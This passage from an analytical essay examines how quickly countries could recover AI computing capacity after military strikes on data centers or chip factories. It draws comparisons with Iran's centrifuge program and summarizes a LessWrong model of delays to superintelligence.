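The dispersal looks less impressive for a single developer, which can't count on borrowing its competitors' chips. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits one gigawatt-scale cluster, Prometheus, with making Meta's latest models possible.

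The United States leads other countries by a wide margin. Of the 96 sites, 14 are in Texas, seven are in Ohio and seven are in Virginia. Epoch AI covers other countries less thoroughly, so a simple count would exaggerate the American lead. An older Epoch AI dataset included only a small part of the world's chips. In May 2025, about three-quarters of the computing it covered was in the United States and 15% was in China. A government can order companies to share chips in an emergency, which would make a national program harder to stop than any single company's program.

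### Sites abroad and in orbit

A country can also spread its computing beyond its borders. To destroy the data centers abroad, an enemy would have to attack a third country, and it might hesitate to bring that country into the war. But the third country may be easier to reach, as the Gulf was for Iran, and its government could seize the chips or cut off their power without an attack.

Chinese companies could also lose access to overseas data centers through US export rules, because many of the best chips there are American. Renting these chips had let Chinese developers use Nvidia hardware that they could not legally import. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).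 The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

The United States can delay some Chinese AI work through regulation, at much less risk than through a missile strike. Such regulation may also push Chinese developers to concentrate their work in China, where American licensing officials have less influence and Chinese air defenses can protect the chips.

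Some companies want to put data centers in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant and they would not have to wait for a grid connection. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 in November 2025, and Google has planned two test satellites for early 2027. A 1 GW cluster would need about 2.5 square kilometers of solar panels at 30% efficiency, and close to a square kilometer of radiators to shed its heat.

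Governments and even amateurs could track a data center in orbit, as they already track other satellites. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites in a weapons test. Thousands of small satellites would take more effort to destroy than one campus. But training needs fast links between the satellites, so they would have to fly close together. Google's design puts 81 of them in a cluster about two kilometers across.

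## How quickly lost capacity can be replaced

An owner that can't hide, bury or disperse its equipment may still recover from a strike by replacing what it loses. How long this takes depends on what survived the attack and how fast factories can make the rest.

### What an attack leaves behind

A country that loses centrifuges to bombing still knows how to build them. Iran had been working on centrifuges for about 40 years when Israel attacked in June 2025, and it had already replaced the roughly 1,000 machines that Stuxnet wrecked. Spare centrifuges and parts may have survived the strikes, in storage or in workshops that inspectors had not seen for four years.

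North Korea's plant at Yongbyon gives a rough idea of how fast a state can install centrifuges. If the guides told Hecker the truth, workers built the hall and installed 2,000 centrifuges in 19 months, a little over 100 a month. At that pace, Iran would need more than 13 years to replace the 16,900 machines it was running in early 2025. But finishing the enrichment of its 60% uranium would take only about 560 SWU, which about 215 machines with the average capacity of those 16,900 could do in a year. Installing 215 machines at the Yongbyon pace would take about two months.

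If Iran can still reach its stock of 60% enriched uranium, about 99% of the enrichment work has survived the strikes. The stock holds enough for about ten bombs, and the remaining enrichment would take about 56 SWU per bomb. Holdren's figures imply about 5,000 SWU for one bomb when starting from natural uranium.

The weights of finished AI models would usually survive too, because owners can easily keep copies elsewhere. The attacker might also have a copy. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. After a strike, an attacker with a stolen copy could have the victim's best model and more chips than the victim to run it on.

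A model's weights are less useful for making a new model than enriched uranium is for making a bomb. Uranium enriched to 60% is close to weapons grade, while a new frontier model usually needs its own long training run. The old model can help by writing code, designing experiments and generating training data, as long as the owner has chips to run it on.

Replacement chips could come from other clusters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing together used less than half. Much of the rest belonged to cloud companies and smaller developers, or was used to select the posts and advertisements people saw on social media. A developer with enough money can rent some of it, even from a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to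 pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2.

An attack on working data centers would also miss the chips that owners had bought but not yet switched on. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six. That leaves the equivalent of four to eight million H100s in shipment, in storage or waiting for installation. Even the lower figure is more than twice what Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was using at the time.

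### Centrifuge workshops and chip factories

A state can make centrifuges in modest workshops, and a weapons program needs only hundreds or a few thousand of them. Some materials, such as the aluminum tubes that North Korea wanted, may have to come from abroad, but a government that already has the materials and designs can keep making centrifuges without foreign suppliers.

No country can make frontier AI chips on its own. Chip production can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialized chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A shortage of one input can stop production much later in the process. The finished processors then go to packaging plants, which join them to stacks of memory. Only a handful of plants can do the most advanced chipmaking or packaging, and one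 company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the best chips.

The owner of a bombed data center can therefore expect new chips to keep arriving, unless the war also stops the chip factories. If it does, the owner has nowhere else to buy them. The United States would depend for its recovery on Taiwan, which China claims and might blockade. A shutdown would hurt China too, because some of the chips smuggled into the country come from the same factories.

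China would have more trouble replacing its losses even if nobody attacked a factory. American export rules restrict which chips it can buy, and its own chips are less powerful and harder to make in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia using Huawei's Ascend chips has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

New chips also need buildings with power and cooling. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, but both times are for buildings that are ready for the equipment. The largest AI sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation. An attack that destroyed many buildings might therefore leave the owners with more chips than they could house.

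Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that a new data center's returns depend more on how soon it gets power than on energy prices or tax incentives. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its value. At the same rate, a gigawatt site would lose about $5 billion for each year it stood idle. That is a strong reason to repair a damaged site quickly, though replacing the whole site would cost far more, about $38 billion.

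### The arithmetic of recovery

How long a country takes to regain its old level of computing capacity depends mostly on how fast that capacity was growing before the attack. Suppose its stock of working AI chips was doubling every T months and an attack destroys a fraction f of them.

If the planned additions continue on schedule, the chips added after t months will equal the original stock multiplied by 2^(t/T) − 1. The country is back at its old level when that equals what it lost:

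Recovery time = T × log2(1 + f)

The planned additions may not continue. Owners might pay for new chips with what they earn from the old ones, for example, so that losing 90% of the chips also cuts new purchases by 90%. The stock then has to double its way up from the fraction that survived:

Recovery time = T × log2(1 / (1 − f))

For an attack that destroys 90% of the chips, the first formula gives 0.93T and the second gives 3.3T.

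There are two recent estimates for T. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, which means it doubled every 7.6 months. Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter has doubled more slowly, about every nine months since 2024, and if this continues, the growth of the whole stock will slow to the same rate. The table uses nine months. With 7.6 months, each figure would be about 16% shorter.

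| Share of chips destroyed | Planned additions continue | Growth depends on what survived |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 8 months | 30 months |
| 99% | 9 months | 60 months |

In the middle column, even total destruction would delay the owners by only one doubling time of nine months, because they were about to add as many chips in that period as they had ever installed. In the right-hand column, each further tenfold reduction in capacity adds another 30 months of delay.

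A rival cares about when the country will reach some later goal, as well as when it will regain its old capacity. Suppose the goal requires four times as many chips as the country had on the day of the attack, and that without an attack the country would get there in 18 months. If it loses 90% of its chips but the planned additions continue, it gets there in just under 21 months. The delay is less than three months because the destroyed chips were a small part of what the project was going to need. If growth instead depends on the surviving chips, the country reaches the goal 30 months late, whatever the goal's size.

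An interruption in chip supply, by contrast, delays only projects that still need more chips. If the factories stop for two years and then resume at their old rate, those projects will be two years late.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI developer whose installed computing keeps growing whether or not it is doing research. If the developer chooses to pause research, it reaches each later level of capability with more computing than it would have had without the pause. An attack that interrupted research but left the chips and their suppliers alone could have the same effect.

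### A model of strikes on AI computing

In 2026 a researcher posted a more detailed model to LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who study AI risk. It estimates how long various attacks would delay the United States or China in developing superintelligence.

In the model, a country needs a set amount of "effective compute" to reach a milestone such as superintelligence or AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra chips, so an algorithm that halves the calculations needed for a given result doubles a country's effective compute.

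Next, the model estimates when each country would reach the target if nobody attacked it. It uses the researcher Romeo Dean's forecast of growth in the world's chip stock, and divides the chips among countries and sites using Epoch AI's data. For software, it uses the AI Futures Project's model of how more computing leads to better algorithms. China's share of the world's AI computing falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the attack, because the researcher expects the United States to close off some of the ways China gets American chips. A simulated attack then removes part of a country's computing, and the delay is how much later that country reaches the target.

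The researcher groups the attacks into minimal, medium and maximal scenarios. The minimal scenario has two versions.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | 50% to 90% of existing computing | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip supply | Advanced chip and packaging plants | A peak delay almost ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
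| Medium | Both together | A similar peak delay, which shrinks more slowly as the attack comes later |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of the new computing each month | The longest delays |

On current trends, each year adds more computing than the last, so even losing 90% of a country's installed computing soon matters little. Attacking the chip supply affects all the chips the country would have installed later, which are most of what it would need to reach superintelligence. This effect fades as the country gets close to superintelligence, because by then it already has most of those chips.

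An attack in the last year of superintelligence's development delays it by at most three years in all of the scenarios. Earlier attacks can cause longer delays, and the researcher's overall estimate is a delay of about one to five years. But governments would find it hard to justify a war early on, when there would be less evidence that the rival was about to build anything dangerous. The attacker would also have to destroy at least several dozen targets, in the homeland of a nuclear power and elsewhere. The researcher thinks this would be enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China.

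The defending government can also take over the surviving chips. In the model, it gives 90% of them, and 90% of all later additions, to its leading AI developer, which stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. After an attack on the chip supply alone, the leading developer can end up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

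By a rough calculation, OpenAI could have kept as much computing for research after an attack that destroyed 90% of American AI computing at the end of 2025, if it had used all its remaining computing for research. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the time. If three-quarters of them were in the United States, 1.2 million would have survived, and OpenAI, as the favored developer, would have received about 1.1 million. Before the attack, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million. If it used 37% of those to serve customers, the share assumed in the model for a leading developer, about 1.1 million were left for research.

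This calculation is too favorable to the defender. The surviving chips would mostly be in smaller sites, which are harder to use for a large training run, and moving the chips or connecting the sites would take time. Every other American company would also lose nearly all of its AI computing, so the economic damage would be severe even if the leading project barely slowed down.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that the defender sticks to its original construction plans and spends whatever that takes. The researcher admits that a real attack would scare off private investors and that the government might not replace their money. The model also relies on a forecast of very rapid software progress near the end, which is one reason late attacks cause so little delay. If AI research speeds up less than the AI Futures Project expects, the defender would need more chips for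 longer, and a late attack could cause a greater delay.

Other assumptions in the model favor the attacker. It starts from a chosen percentage of destroyed computing, without testing whether an attacker could find and reach enough sites to destroy that much. It also ignores retaliation, which might set the attacker's own AI program back further than its rival's.

The researcher doubts that the time gained would be used well. A country that survived such an attack would probably move its AI work into hardened military sites, become more secretive and treat the attacker as an enemy. That would make it harder to negotiate limits on AI or to do careful safety research. The researcher concludes that strikes on computing can't delay superintelligence indefinitely, but leaves open whether cyberattacks or sanctions might deter a rival.

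### Better software on fewer chips

A country can also recover by getting more out of the chips it has left. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. If this continued after an attack that destroyed 90% of a country's chips, the country could do the same work as before with fewer chips. The recovery times in the table would then fall from 8 months to about 5 if planned additions continued, and from 30 months to about 14 if growth depended on the surviving chips.

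Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured slower progress. They trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient and improvements in the models themselves made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year. At that rate, the 30-month recovery would take about 18 months. Each experiment used at most 10^19 calculations, about a ten-millionth of a frontier run, and none used AI companies' private methods. If most of the progress does come from data, a country under attack could easily keep that progress, since datasets are files that can be copied.

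Newer evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study of these figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

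For a country that has just lost most of its chips, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its size. A model's loss falls when researchers find better methods or train larger models on more chips. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that both happened at once. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could use all of these together. A developer that had lost its largest clusters in an attack could keep the improvements but could not repeat the increase in scale.

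The measurements may also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. He doubts this but notes that OpenAI used little test data. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn much of their skill at science and programming. GPT-5.2 was far more capable in use than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, but its loss was only slightly better.

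Software research needs chips because researchers test new ideas by training models. After losing 90% of their computing, they could run far fewer tests. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that AI's help with research has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of computing holding it back. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims that computing limits research, but that a shortage could still slow progress later. His evidence comes from companies whose chip supply was growing quickly, so we can infer little from it about a company that had just lost most of its chips.

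Some improvements also work only at large scale. In an invented example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer limited to small runs might never notice its value. Davidson thinks this effect is probably small for companies whose chip supply stops growing, because they measure their progress every few months at close to their current scale. The effect would be larger for a company forced back to a tenth of its former scale.

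Any published software improvement would also help the attacker, which still has its chips. Software progress therefore helps the attacked country regain its old abilities sooner than its lead.

### Investors, insurers and repeated strikes

The shortest recovery times all assume that companies would keep building as they did before the attack, but they might not. The insurance problem that Axios raised after the Gulf strikes would be far worse for a $40 billion site if an enemy had just destroyed the country's data centers. Lenders would want to know who would bear the loss from another attack.

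If only a share s of the planned additions go ahead, the recovery time becomes T × log2(1 + f/s), where T is the doubling time and f is the fraction of chips destroyed. With 90% of the chips destroyed and a nine-month doubling time, recovery takes 8 months at the planned building rate, 13 months at half that rate, and 20 months at a quarter of it.

Companies would have little spare cash to make up the difference. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. To keep building at that pace, they would have to borrow or sell shares, and an attack would make both harder while cutting the income from their existing sites. Financing has not been the main limit in peacetime, and in a study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI judged it unlikely to be the immediate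 obstacle.

A government could instead insure the sites itself, as governments have insured ships in wartime, or buy the chips. The Gulf states kept expanding their data centers after Iran's strikes in 2026, but those strikes damaged only a few buildings, so the expansion is weak evidence of what investors would do after a country lost most of its chips.

Repeated attacks would have the same effect as lost investment. If an attacker destroyed 90% of the chips and then 90% of everything new, s would be 0.1 and recovery would take 30 months, the same as if growth depended entirely on the surviving chips. Stopping the chip factories as well would make recovery take longer. But the attacker would have to keep finding and hitting new sites while the defender moved its remaining chips into smaller or better protected ones.

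If Iran held off restarting enrichment because it feared more bombing, then fear of another attack can delay recovery as much as the damage does. A country with nuclear weapons would have much less reason to put off rebuilding its data centers for fear of a second strike.
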